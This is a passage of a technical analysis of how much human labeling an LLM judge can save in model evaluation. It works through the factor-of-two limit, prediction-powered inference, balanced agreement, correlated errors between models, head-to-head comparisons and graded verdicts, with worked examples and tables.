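The proof compares the judge with a program that passes every answer unread, rather than comparing the judge's knowledge with the model's. This program agrees with the truth on a share b of the answers and saves no labels. If AG ≤ b, the judge does no better than the program on agreement, the measure that developers usually report. In the worked example, the judge agrees with the truth on 89% of the answers, and the program would agree on 90%.

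Dorner and colleagues stress that the theorem therefore applies however high the agreement is. A judge that agrees with experts on 98% of answers is still subject to the limit if it grades a model that is right 99% of the time.

The next table shows one judge, with p = q = 0.9, as it grades better and better models. The judge's agreement is 90% throughout. The values of τ assume unlimited verdicts.

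| True score b | Correct rejections | ρ² | τ | Ceiling 2b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 86% | 0.63 | 2.71 | does not apply |
| 0.80 | 69% | 0.53 | 2.14 | does not apply |
| 0.90 | 50% | 0.39 | 1.64 | 1.80 |
| 0.95 | 32% | 0.25 | 1.34 | 1.90 |
| 0.99 | 8% | 0.07 | 1.07 | 1.98 |

The judge's accuracy on right answers and on wrong answers is the same in every row, but stronger models give fewer wrong answers. The weakest model gets 400 of 1,000 answers wrong, and the judge rejects 360 of those along with 60 right ones. The strongest model gets only 10 wrong, and the judge rejects 9 of those along with 99 right ones. Medical screening for rare diseases has the same problem, because even an accurate test flags more healthy people than sick ones.

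In the last two rows, the ceiling rises while the actual saving falls. The ceiling of 2b allows for a judge whose agreement is as high as the true score, and the judge in the table falls further short of that as the models improve. An evaluator who knows both AG and b can use a tighter limit. The published proof's formula for q = 1 gives the highest ρ² any judge can have at those values, provided 0.5 ≤ AG ≤ b. With AG = 0.90 and b = 0.99, the highest ρ² is about 0.08, so no judge could save more than about 8% of the labels at these values.

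The inequality AG ≤ b requires only that the model make no more errors than the judge does in grading it. Dorner and colleagues had in mind new models graded by older, weaker judges, but the condition can also hold for an old model on an easy test. If the model gets 97% of the answers right and the judge grades 95% of them correctly, the limit applies, regardless of which is newer or more capable on harder material.

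Since plain agreement rewards a judge for passing everything, a natural remedy is to give right and wrong answers equal weight. Dorner and colleagues define balanced agreement as (p + q)/2, which is one half for the constant verdict no matter how good the model is. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend the same measure for choosing between judges. They argue that plain accuracy and other common metrics depend on how many answers are right, and can favor judges that distort the estimated score. Balanced accuracy ranks judges in the same order as Youden's J statistic, J = p + q − 1, which already appeared as a factor in the covariance of scores and verdicts. In terms of J, the squared correlation is

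ρ² = J² × b(1−b) / [m(1−m)].

The judge in the table has J = 0.8 in every row, but its ρ² falls from 0.63 to 0.07 because the variance of the ground truth, b(1−b), shrinks much faster than the variance of the verdicts, m(1−m). Balanced agreement, unlike plain agreement, can identify a judge that passes everything, but high balanced agreement does not guarantee a large saving in labels when the model being evaluated is nearly always right.

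Dorner and colleagues use balanced agreement to bound ρ². For given b and J, ρ² lies between 4b(1−b)J² and |J|. With b = 0.9 and J = 0.8, the range is 0.23 to 0.80, and this judge's actual value is 0.39. In their experiments with real models, the best possible saving was much closer to the lower bound than to the upper. The lower bound approaches 0 as b approaches 1, however large J is.

### Judges that are usually wrong

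The condition also requires AG to be at least 0.5. Without a requirement like this, the theorem would be false. A judge that was wrong about every answer would have an agreement of zero, which is no higher than b, yet it would be as useful as a perfect judge. Reversing every verdict changes the agreement from AG to 1 − AG and changes the sign of the correlation, but it does not change ρ².

A less extreme case shows how the limit can fail. Let b = 0.9 and p = q = 0.05, so the judge agrees with the experts on 5% of answers. The reversed judge has p = q = 0.95 and agrees on 95%, more than the constant verdict does. Both judges have a ρ² of 0.61 and a τ of 2.53.

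The lower condition is stricter than it needs to be. The short proof uses it only to establish that accepted answers are at least as likely to be right as wrong, π₁ ≥ 1/2. Subtracting the share of wrong answers from the agreement gives

AG − (1−b) = bp − (1−b)(1−q),

which is the share of answers that are right and accepted, minus the share that are wrong and accepted. So π₁ ≥ 1/2 holds exactly when AG ≥ 1−b, and the bound τ ≤ 2b is valid whenever

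1−b ≤ AG ≤ b.

The ends of this range are the agreement rates of two judges that ignore what they grade. One rejects everything and agrees with the experts on a share 1−b of the answers, and the other accepts everything and agrees on a share b. To avoid the limit, a judge must agree with the experts more often than the judge that accepts everything, or less often than the one that rejects everything. For a model with a true score of 90%, the ceiling of 1.8 applies to every judge whose agreement rate is between 10% and 90%.

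## When the limit is reached and how a better judge raises it

For a given true score b above one half, only one judge that meets the condition 0.5 ≤ AG ≤ b reaches the ceiling τ = 2b. It rejects every wrong answer (q = 1) and an equal number of right ones, so p = (2b−1)/b. Every answer it accepts is therefore right, as are half of those it rejects. It makes as many errors as the model does, so its agreement is exactly b.

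The accepted answers contribute no variance because they are all correct. The rejected ones make up a share 2(1−b) of the total, and each has the variance of a fair coin flip, 1/4. The remaining variance is therefore (1−b)/2, and the original variance, b(1−b), is 2b times as large. The table gives this judge's verdicts on 1,000 answers and its saving with unlimited verdicts.

| True score b | Accepted (all right) | Rejected, right | Rejected, wrong | p | ρ² | τ |
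|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 200 | 400 | 400 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 1.2 |
| 0.75 | 500 | 250 | 250 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| 0.90 | 800 | 100 | 100 | 0.89 | 0.44 | 1.8 |
| 0.99 | 980 | 10 | 10 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 1.98 |

The short proof shows why no other judge does as well. Each wrong answer must contribute exactly one half to the remaining variance, which happens only in a group where half the answers are right. The two groups can't both be half right unless b is 0.5, so one of them must contain no wrong answers. When AG is at least 0.5, that must be the accepted group.

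A program that passes an answer only if it matches a reference word for word makes errors of this kind. It never passes a wrong answer, but it fails right answers that are phrased differently. It would reach the limit only if the number of right answers it failed also equaled the number of wrong answers the model gave.

The best possible τ approaches two only when the model's and the judge's error rates both go to zero while staying about equal. If the model is right 99% of the time and the judge agrees with the truth on 98% of answers, the judge makes twice as many errors as the model, and the best possible τ is 1.49, down from 1.98 with a 99% accurate judge. The limit is lower for weaker models. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4, and estimates that a ρ² of 0.4 multiplies the effective sample size by about 1.5. A judge that meets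 the theorem's condition can reach a ρ² of 0.4 only if the model's true score is at least 83%.

A judge can also easily fall short of the ceiling. Suppose b = 0.99 and the judge always makes 10 errors per 1,000 answers, so its agreement is 99%. Then τ is 1.98 if it catches all 10 wrong answers, 1.80 if it catches nine, and 1.32 if it catches five. If it catches none, it accepts every answer and saves no labels.

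### Judges that save little or nothing

Proposition 11 of Dorner and colleagues gives the cap of 1.125 for judges that reverse a ranking. In the earlier example, where the judge is 80% accurate and the model is 90% accurate, the judge rejects 100 of every 1,000 answers. All 100 rejected answers are correct, and the 900 accepted answers include every wrong one. The verdicts therefore do little to help find the wrong answers, and τ is only about 1.01.

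For a judge of accuracy a, ρ² is largest when the model's true score lies halfway between a and 1, where it equals

ρ² = [(1−a)/(1+a)]².

The best τ falls quickly as the judge improves. The cap of 1.125 applies to a judge that barely beats chance. The best τ is 1.07 at 60% accuracy and 1.01 at 80%, as in the example. A more accurate judge is less useful here because a model that is strictly better than the judge has less room to differ from it.

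The correlation in this case is negative, since an accepted answer is less likely to be right than a rejected one. The best weight λ* is also negative, about −0.11 in the example with unlimited verdicts. Software that restricts the weight to between 0 and 1 would set it to zero and lose the small saving. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, applied PPI to comparisons of machine translation systems and left the weight unconstrained, so even a negatively correlated metric could save labels.

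Other judges save nothing at all, such as the unbiased judge described earlier that accepts a share b of the answers at random (Proposition 8). It has p = b and q = 1−b, so its agreement is b² + (1−b)², and a true score of

b = [1 + √(2r−1)]/2

gives it any agreement r from one half up. For 99% agreement, b must be about 0.995.

### What balanced agreement guarantees

If a judge's agreement lies between 1−b and b, its verdicts may be uncorrelated with the truth, so raw agreement in this range doesn't guarantee any saving. Balanced agreement does set a minimum saving, through the bounds given earlier (Theorem 12 of Dorner and colleagues), 4b(1−b)J² ≤ ρ² ≤ |J|, where J = p + q − 1. The lower bound follows from the formula ρ² = J²b(1−b)/[m(1−m)], because m(1−m) is at most 1/4, with equality when the judge accepts exactly half the answers.

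A corollary of the upper bound is easier to apply. If the judge does no worse than chance, ρ² is at most the smaller of p and q. A judge that catches 30% of the wrong answers can therefore save at most 30% of the labels, even if it never marks a right answer wrong.

The range between the two bounds is wide because J does not reflect which rate is higher. At b = 0.9, two judges with J = 0.8 can have very different values of τ. One accepts every right answer and rejects 80% of the wrong ones, so it makes 20 errors per 1,000 answers and has a τ of 4.6. The other rejects every wrong answer but accepts only 80% of the right ones, so it makes 180 errors and has a τ of 1.4.

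Collot and colleagues recommend using balanced accuracy to choose judges, and they describe two cases from their own work in which balanced accuracy and plain accuracy favor different judges. Their counts are also enough to calculate ρ². In the first case, 8.3% of the responses were violations, and in the second, 20% showed the behavior the judges were meant to detect.

| Case and judge | Agreement | Balanced agreement | ρ² |
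|---|---|---|---|
| First case, judge A | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| First case, judge B | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Second case, judge A | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.12 |
| Second case, judge B | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.17 |

Balanced agreement is higher for judge A in both cases. In the first, either judge could save about 18% of labels, so the choice hardly matters. In the second, judge B would save more labels, and plain agreement correctly ranks it higher. Collot and colleagues had in mind a different use, comparing models by their raw verdicts. J is the natural measure there because a true difference between two models shows up in the average verdicts multiplied by J. They acknowledge that bias correction needs a high correlation to save many labels. An evaluator who already has labeled answers can estimate ρ² directly and doesn't need either substitute.

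J matters more with the Rogan–Gladen estimator, because its large-sample variance contains the factor 1/J². In simulations by Chen and colleagues with p = q = 0.6 (J = 0.2), the Rogan–Gladen confidence intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those of tuned PPI.

### Judges more accurate than the model

When the judge makes fewer errors than the model, the ceiling rises. Let ε be the ratio of the two error rates,

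ε = (1−AG)/(1−b),

so that ε = 1/2 means the judge disagrees with the truth half as often as the model gets an answer wrong. Dorner and colleagues prove in Theorem 16 that τ ≤ 2/ε for any ε up to 1, provided that b and AG are both at least one half. The bound is 4 at ε = 1/2 and 20 at ε = 1/10. It is valid but loose, and for yes-or-no verdicts a short calculation gives the exact limit.

The squared correlation is the share of the ground truth's variance that the verdicts explain:

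ρ² = [(bp)²/m + (b(1−p))²/(1−m) − b²] / [b(1−b)].

With b fixed, bp and m are linear in p and q. The function x²/y is convex for positive y, so ρ² is jointly convex in p and q. Fixing the agreement as well confines p and q to a line segment, and a convex function on a segment is largest at one of the endpoints. When ε is at most 1 and b is at least one half, the endpoints correspond to the two judges that each make only one kind of error.

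- If q = 1, the judge rejects all the wrong answers, a share 1−b of the total, and a further share ε(1−b) that are right. The remaining variance is (1−b)ε/(1+ε), which gives τ = b/ε + b.
- If p = 1, the judge accepts all the right answers and a share ε of the wrong ones. The same calculation gives τ = b/ε + (1−b).

Because b is at least one half, the strict judge with q = 1 does at least as well as the lenient one, and the exact limit is

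τ ≤ b(1 + 1/ε).

At ε = 1 this is the familiar 2b. The next table compares it with the published bound.

| Error ratio ε | Published bound 2/ε | Exact limit, b near 1 | Exact limit, b = 0.9 | Exact limit, b = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1/2 | 4 | 3 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| 1/4 | 8 | 5 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| 1/9 | 18 | 10 | 9.0 | 8.0 |

For a very accurate judge and a model that is nearly always right, the published bound is almost twice the exact limit, because the proof uses a loose lower bound on the error. Theorem 16 rests on Theorem 15, which replaces each verdict with the recalibrated verdict π and measures its average error as 2π(1−π). Theorem 16 then uses a lower bound of ε(1−b) on this error, but for the strict judge the error is 2ε(1−b)/(1+ε). The two are equal at ε = 1, but as ε shrinks, the error approaches twice the lower bound.

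Agreement is a much better guide to the saving when the judge is clearly more accurate than the model. In a group of answers of which a share π is right, the variance π(1−π) is never larger than the error rate of the best guess. The best guess from the judge's verdicts errs no more often than the judge, so the remaining variance is at most the judge's error rate, ε(1−b). Therefore τ ≥ b/ε, again with unlimited verdicts, and τ lies between b/ε and b/ε + b. For a model with b = 0.9, a judge with 99% agreement has a τ between 9 and 9.9, whichever kind of error it makes. With 90% agreement, τ can be anywhere from 1 to 1.8.

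The kind of error still matters to a developer who wants to improve a judge near the limit. In the worked example, where b = 0.9, p = 0.9 and q = 0.8, the judge rejects 90 right answers and accepts 20 wrong ones in every 1,000 answers, and τ is 1.45 with unlimited verdicts. Correcting the 20 wrong acceptances raises τ to 1.90, while correcting 20 of the wrong rejections raises it to 1.58. Either change raises agreement from 89% to 91%. To get well beyond a factor of two, however, the developer has to correct the wrong rejections, because there are so many more of them. Correcting all 90 and none of the wrong acceptances raises τ to 4.6.

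For a tenfold saving, the exact limit requires

ε ≤ b/(10−b),

which is about one ninth for a model that is nearly always right and slightly less for weaker ones. If the model's true score is 80%, the judge must agree with the truth on at least 98.3% of answers. If it is 90%, the judge needs 99.0%, and if it is 99%, about 99.9%. The published bound appears to permit a tenfold saving at 98% agreement when b = 0.9, but the exact limit there is 5.4. The evaluator also needs enough verdicts. With n labels and N further verdicts, even a perfect judge gives a τ of only (N+n)/n, so a factor of ten takes at least nine further verdicts for every expert label.

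## The accuracy condition in multiple-choice, head-to-head and hard tests

The factor-of-two limit is usually summarized as a rule about judges that are no more accurate than the model they grade. The theorem itself compares the judge's agreement, meaning how often its verdicts are right, to the model's true score. The two conditions are equivalent on questions with two possible answers if the judge grades by comparing the model's answer with its own. Such a judge's verdict is right exactly when its own answer is right, so its agreement equals its accuracy, a.

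A third option breaks this link. If the correct answer is A, the model says B and the judge says C, then the judge rejects a wrong answer without knowing the right one. Dorner and colleagues point out that with more than two options the judge's accuracy is only a lower bound on its agreement, and that agreement can change from one model to the next. Written out,

AG = a + P(judge and model are both wrong, with different answers).

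So a judge can be less accurate than the model and still have AG above b, where the theorem says nothing.

### A less accurate judge that saves more than half

Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly (90% accuracy) and a judge answers 850 correctly (85%), all of them questions the model also gets right. The model alone is then right on 50 questions, and both are wrong on the remaining 100. Suppose also that they never give the same wrong answer.

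The judge accepts 850 answers, all of them right, and rejects 150, of which 100 are wrong and 50 are right. Its agreement is 95%, ten points above its own accuracy on the questions and five above the model's. The remaining variance is 0.15 × 1/3 × 2/3, or about 0.033, against an original 0.09. With unlimited verdicts, τ is therefore 2.7, and the judge saves 63% of the labels even though it is worse than the model at answering the questions.

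The summary would still be wrong with a larger constant. If the judge's accuracy rises to 89% and everything else in the example stays the same, the judge wrongly rejects 10 answers, its agreement is 99% and τ is 9.9. As its accuracy approaches the model's 90%, τ grows without limit.

All of this assumes that the judge and the model never give the same wrong answer. Each time they do, a wrong answer moves from the rejected group to the accepted one, where right answers far outnumber wrong ones. The table keeps the accuracies at 90% and 85% and varies the share of the model's errors on which the judge gives the same wrong answer.

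| Share of errors in common | Situation with this share | Agreement | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Wrong answers never coincide | 0.95 | 2.70 |
| 1/9 | Random errors, ten options | 0.94 | 2.09 |
| 1/3 | Random errors, four options | 0.92 | 1.48 |
| 1/2 | Random errors, three options | 0.90 | 1.25 |
| 60% | Average for language models, four options | 0.89 | 1.15 |
| All | Two options | 0.85 | 1.01 |

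The label saving drops below one half once the judge and the model share about 13.5% of the model's errors. Their agreement stays above the true score until they share half of those errors. Between those two points, the theorem does not apply, but τ is still below two.

The example is also favorable in that the judge fails every question the model fails. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 15 of the 1,000 questions. Agreement could then be at most 86.5%, below the model's true score, and the theorem would apply. A less accurate judge can escape the theorem only if the share of questions on which it and the model give different wrong answers exceeds b − a.

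### How often language models share wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. It used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions from HELM, a public leaderboard run at Stanford. Random errors would match a third of the time. On average, pairs of models agreed 60% of the time when both were wrong, and 97.5% of pairs agreed more often than chance. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions that mostly had ten options, the average was 42%, against 13% by chance.

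In the example above, where the judge fails on all the questions the model fails, these averages would give a τ of about 1.15 and 1.34. The rate is even higher for the most accurate models. Kim and colleagues' regression implies a rate of about 74% for two HELM models from different companies that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. Choosing a judge from another company helps only a little, since a shared developer adds just two percentage points to the rate on HELM. On the larger leaderboard, a shared developer adds seven points and a shared base architecture adds eight.

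An average like this combines very different questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions, each with nine wrong options, that all 37 of its models got wrong. The share of models that chose the most popular wrong option was spread about evenly between the 23% expected by chance and 100%. For an evaluator who samples questions at random, only the overall rate matters, because b, p and q determine τ.

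Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure of model similarity that adjusts for accuracy. It compares two models' rate of agreement with the rate expected from two independent models of the same accuracy, and it counts different wrong answers as disagreement. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both test collections. Question difficulty explained little of the trend.

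Most AI judges read free text rather than pick from a list of options, so it matters whether shared mistakes affect them too. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark written answers as right or wrong without a reference answer. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them on the multiple-choice version of the questions. The correlation between score and similarity averaged 0.84, and it remained positive for every judge after controlling for the graded model's accuracy. This evidence is observational, but the pattern would be expected if judges pass errors they would make themselves.

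Among more recent models, the rate of shared errors still varies a good deal from pair to pair. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested 38 models on ten benchmarks, drawing five answers per question from each model. They measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer, as a share of the cases in which at least one was wrong. For four example pairs on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the rate ran from 2% to 47%. Their denominator includes more cases than that of Kim and colleagues, so their rates come out lower. In the example with 90% and 85% accuracy, at least one of the two is wrong on 150 questions, so rates of 2% and 47% would mean that the judge shares 3% and 70% of the model's errors, giving τ values of 2.5 and 1.1 respectively.

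Tieman and Markou also found a way to predict which pairs of models fail together. They measured how much a file-compression program could shorten one model's text by using patterns in the other's, after allowing for how often each character occurs. Excess shared failure was about half as large among the most dissimilar pairs as among the most similar ones. Similarity in meaning had almost no such relationship with shared failure. An evaluator might use a compression measure like this to choose a judge, although nobody has yet shown that it would save labels.

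### A more realistic version of the example

The calculation needs both the rate of shared answers and how often the judge and the model fail on the same questions. For 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Chen (2026) reported in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* an average correlation between models' errors of 0.46 on a mix of easier tests and 0.38 on the harder MMLU-Pro. These figures are based only on whether each answer was wrong. As Li, Yu and Li (2026) note in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, such scoring hides which wrong answer a model gave, so the rate of shared answers has to come from another source.

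With a correlation of 0.46, a 90% accurate model and an 85% accurate judge would both fail on about 65 of 1,000 questions, instead of the 100 in the example. Even if they never gave the same wrong answer, τ would be 1.96. If they gave the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions both failed, as on HELM, agreement would be about 88% and τ about 1.24. If the judge were 89% accurate, with the same correlation and the same 60% rate, agreement would be 91%, slightly above the model's true score. The theorem would not apply, but τ would still be only about 1.46.

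The summary therefore holds in these cases, though partly for reasons that are not in the theorem. The inputs are averages from different models and tests, so a particular pair could do much better or much worse.

The same numbers also give the direction of the judge's bias. With this kind of grading, the bias is the share of questions on which the judge and the model give the same wrong answer, minus the share on which only the model is right. For the 85% accurate judge it is 3.9% minus 8.5%, so the judge would put the model's accuracy at about 85% instead of 90%. Kim and colleagues observed this pattern when they used the best model from each provider on HELM to grade the others. The judges understated the accuracy of models better than themselves and overstated that of weaker ones.

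Polling many models doesn't reliably produce a stronger judge. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that on multiple-choice questions, the models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote didn't always select that answer. An evaluator who used the majority vote to grade the best model would have a judge about six percentage points less accurate than the model.

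### Tests that the model mostly fails

The theorem requires 0.5 ≤ AG ≤ b, which is impossible when the true score is below one half. On a test that a model mostly fails, it is therefore silent as stated. But nothing in the mathematics depends on which outcome counts as a 1. Relabel every wrong answer as 1 and every right answer as 0, and do the same to the verdicts. Agreement and squared correlation stay the same, while the true score becomes 1 − b. So

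if 0.5 ≤ AG ≤ 1−b, then τ ≤ 2(1−b).

As with strong models, the lower condition can be looser, and the bound holds whenever AG lies between b and 1−b. The baseline is now a judge that rejects every answer. If a model is right on 30% of questions, this judge agrees with the experts on 70% of the model's answers but saves no labels. Every judge with agreement between 30% and 70% has a τ of at most 1.4.

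The best kind of error is also different for a model that is usually wrong. The ideal judge accepts every right answer, along with some wrong ones, instead of catching every wrong answer. Of 1,000 answers, the judge that reaches 1.4 accepts all 300 right ones and 300 wrong ones, and rejects the other 400.

Goel and colleagues give an example of a judge falling far short on a difficult test, using questions from MMLU-Pro. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, scored 41% on the multiple-choice version, but Qwen2.5-72B, a larger model from the same family acting as judge, marked 71% of its written answers as correct. The same judge passed 67% of the written answers from Llama-3.1-70B, which had scored 51% on multiple choice. If the small model's written answers were also right 41% of the time, the judge must have passed at least half of the wrong ones. Suppose it also passed every right answer, which is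 the most favorable case for a judge that accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. Agreement would then be 70%, above the 59% that a judge rejecting everything would reach, so the limit would not apply, but τ would still be only 1.40.

On hard tests with many possible answers, a judge's accuracy is a poor predictor of how often its grades agree with the ground truth. A judge that picks among ten options at random is right 10% of the time. When it grades a model with a true score of 30%, it agrees with the ground truth on 66% of the answers, because it rejects 90% of all answers and most answers are wrong. It saves no labels, since it rejects right answers as often as wrong ones.

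A judge with some knowledge can do far better than its accuracy suggests. If the model is right on 40% of questions and the judge is right on 35%, all of them among the model's 40%, then both are wrong on 60%. The judge's performance therefore depends heavily on how often their wrong answers match. The table shows the result for several match rates.

| Share of errors in common | Agreement | τ |
|---|---|---|
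| None | 0.95 | 5.20 |
| 1/9 | 0.88 | 2.36 |
| 42% | 0.70 | 1.26 |
| 60% | 0.59 | 1.10 |

Agreement falls below 60% only in the last row, where the mirrored limit applies and caps τ at 1.2. At the rates Kim and colleagues measured on multiple-choice questions, the judge saves between a tenth and a fifth of the labels. It could save most of them if the judge and the model it grades hardly ever gave the same wrong answer.

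Free-response questions might come closer to that case, because they offer no tempting wrong options and allow many more wrong answers. Models still fail on the same questions, however. When Chen gave models the GPQA-Diamond questions in free-response form, every model failed on 12.7% of them. In a larger pool, all 67 models failed on 5.2% of a set of open-ended mathematics problems. Both figures come from right-or-wrong grades, so they don't measure how often the models gave the same wrong answer. On a hard free-response test, a weaker judge could save a tenth of the labels or most of them, depending on that rate.

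### Head-to-head comparisons

In a head-to-head test, where raters choose the better of two responses, the true score b is the evaluated model's win rate. If its rivals are of similar strength, b is close to one half. The condition 0.5 ≤ AG ≤ b then covers only judges that barely do better than a coin flip, so the theorem does not apply to any judge accurate enough to be useful.

The saving can be calculated directly. At a win rate of one half, p + q − 1 equals 2AG − 1 whatever the balance between the two kinds of error. If the errors are symmetric, so that p = q, the judge also picks each side half the time, and scores and verdicts have the same variance. The squared correlation is then (2AG − 1)², which gives

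τ = 1/[1 − (2AG − 1)²].

To reach two, a judge needs (2AG − 1)² = 1/2, or an agreement of about 85.4%.

Symmetric errors are the least useful kind here. If the judge leans toward one side, its verdicts vary less while their covariance with the ground truth stays the same, so the correlation rises. The exact limit from the previous section gives the other extreme, where all the judge's errors favor the same side. The table shows both extremes for a win rate of one half and unlimited verdicts.

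| Agreement | τ, symmetric errors | τ, all errors on one side |
|---|---|---|
| 66% | 1.11 | 1.24 |
| 71% | 1.21 | 1.36 |
| 80% | 1.56 | 1.75 |
| 83.3% | 1.80 | 2.00 |
| 85.4% | 2.00 | 2.21 |
| 92% | 3.40 | 3.63 |

When wins and losses are equally common, a judge needs at least 83.3% agreement to halve the number of labels, and any judge above 85.4% can do so. Agreement is a good guide to the saving in this case, unlike on tests where the model is nearly always right.

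If win rates are even and errors are symmetric, the automated grader in GDPval, the test of work tasks, would save about 10% of the labels, given its 66% agreement with experts. A second expert in its place, at 71% agreement, would save only about 18%. The 85% agreement on MT-Bench would give a τ of 1.96, just short of two.

Current judges fall on both sides of the threshold, depending on the material. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses, shown in random order. On average, the three judges were right on 92% of 400 pairs from RewardBench, a test of preference judgments, and 71% of 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of safety-related preferences. If these rates carried over to a test with even win rates and symmetric errors, the verdicts would save 71% of the labels at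 the higher accuracy and 18% at the lower. The difference between the two sets of pairs matters far more here than whether the judge is newer or stronger than the models it compares.

With only two responses to choose from, two judges that are both wrong about a pair always make the same error, so all that matters is whether they are wrong about the same pairs. These judges often were, although each came from a different company. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56 on RewardBench and 0.60 on PKU-SafeRLHF. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a majority vote of the three was right 68% of the time, which was below their average individual accuracy. Hossain and colleagues also combined six leading models with five smaller open-weight models, whose errors were less correlated with those of the leading models. This larger panel was right 71.3% of the time, still about 14 points below the threshold.

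For judges with symmetric errors, the threshold rises as the win rate moves away from 50%. It is 86.9% when the model wins 70% of its comparisons, 89.0% at 80% and 92.9% at 90%. By symmetry, it is also 92.9% when the model loses 90% of its comparisons.

### Is judging as hard as answering?

Dorner and colleagues anticipate part of this. They use agreement to indicate the judge's ability and the true score to indicate the model's, and they say they focus on tasks where judging is about as difficult as performing, so that the two are comparable. Two-class questions are their main example. They make exceptions for tasks that are much easier to judge than to perform and for tasks with plenty of data to train a specialized evaluator.

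This defense works well for tasks where checking is different from answering. A judge that runs a program against a set of tests doesn't need to know how to write the program, so there is no reason to expect its agreement to stay below the model's score. Goel and colleagues consider AI judges most promising for such tasks, but warn that a judge may still favor models similar to itself because of their style.

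The defense is weaker for multiple-choice questions. In the example with 90% and 85% accuracy, the judge does the same task as the model, less accurately, and can still save 63% of the labels. Judging might still count as the easier task if rejecting a wrong answer is easier than finding the right one. But the only sign that it was easier would be that agreement exceeds the true score, so "about as hard" would just restate the theorem's condition. An evaluator could not use it to tell in advance whether the limit applies.

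The claim is easier to defend as an empirical one about multiple-choice tests, where language models share enough of their wrong answers that a judge less accurate than the model it judges will rarely save more than half the labels. Kim and colleagues' measurements support this for typical pairs of models, but the wide range Tieman and Markou found shows that exceptions are possible. There is much less evidence either way for hard free-response tests.

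In head-to-head tests, comparing the judge's ability with the model's is meaningless, because a win rate depends on the opponents. Suppose a judge picks the experts' choice 80% of the time, whichever side the experts prefer. Against equal rivals, the model wins half its comparisons, the theorem does not apply, and τ is 1.56. With the same judge but weaker rivals, the same model might win 85%. The judge's 80% agreement is then below the model's true score, so the theorem applies, and τ falls to 1.29.

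## Graded verdicts and graded scores

An AI judge can give the probability that an answer is right, or a mark out of ten, instead of just accepting or rejecting it. Experts can also give marks, for instance when they rate essays. If only the judge's verdicts are graded, a limit closely related to the factor-of-two limit still holds. The limit fails when the ground truth is graded, although correlation still determines the saving from tuned PPI.

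### Graded verdicts on right-or-wrong answers

Suppose the ground-truth score s is still 1 or 0, but the verdict s̃ can be any number from 0 to 1. For multiple-choice tests, Dorner and colleagues use the probability that the judge assigns to the option the model chose. If the model answers B and the judge gives B a probability of 70%, the verdict is 0.7.

An evaluator cannot assume that a graded verdict is the probability that the answer is right. A cautious judge might give every right answer 0.6 and every wrong answer 0.5. These verdicts look almost uninformative, but they separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly. The recalibrated verdict π is the actual probability that an answer is right given the judge's verdict. For this judge, π is 1 after a verdict of 0.6 and 0 after a verdict of 0.5.

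To carry the condition AG ≤ b over to graded verdicts, Dorner and colleagues define soft agreement,

SO(s̃) = E[s s̃ + (1−s)(1−s̃)],

the average probability that the verdicts give to the truth. For yes-or-no verdicts it equals AG. If the cautious judge grades a model with a true score of 0.9, its soft agreement is only 0.59, well below b, yet its verdicts could replace nearly all the labels. A limit based on raw soft agreement would therefore be false. Dorner and colleagues use the soft agreement of the recalibrated verdicts, SO(π), which is 1 for this judge. They prove two results:

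- Proposition 9: if a yes-or-no judge has 0.5 ≤ AG ≤ b, then 0.5 ≤ SO(π) ≤ b.
- Theorem 10: if SO(π) ≤ b, then ρ² ≤ 1/2, and tuned PPI has τ ≤ 2.

The proof of Theorem 10 begins by replacing the raw verdict s̃ with π, the function of the verdict that predicts the ground-truth score with the smallest squared error. Tuned PPI in effect predicts the score with a linear function of s̃, whose squared error can't be smaller than that of π. The score therefore correlates at least as strongly with π as with s̃, so any upper limit on the correlation with π also applies to s̃.

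An answer with recalibrated verdict π is right with probability π, so it adds π² + (1−π)² to the soft agreement on average. This equals 1 − 2π(1−π), and averaging over all answers gives

SO(π) = 1 − 2E[π(1−π)].

The last expectation is the variance that remains once the verdicts are known, which equals (1−ρ²)b(1−b) if ρ² is the squared correlation between s and π. Therefore

1 − ρ² = [1 − SO(π)] / [2b(1−b)].

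If SO(π) ≤ b, the numerator is at least 1−b, which gives ρ² ≤ 1 − 1/(2b), and this is below one half.

### An assumption close to its conclusion

Every step from soft agreement to correlation is reversible, so for recalibrated verdicts, SO(π) ≤ b holds exactly when ρ² ≤ 1 − 1/(2b). The assumption of Theorem 10 is therefore equivalent to the bound τ ≤ 2b, which the theorem only loosens to τ ≤ 2. Measuring SO(π) takes the same data as measuring ρ², so an evaluator can't learn anything from the theorem that they couldn't learn from the correlation.

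Proposition 9 starts from AG ≤ b, a comparison between the judge's errors and the model's. Together with the formula for 1 − ρ², it gives another proof of Theorem 6, but it applies only to yes-or-no verdicts.

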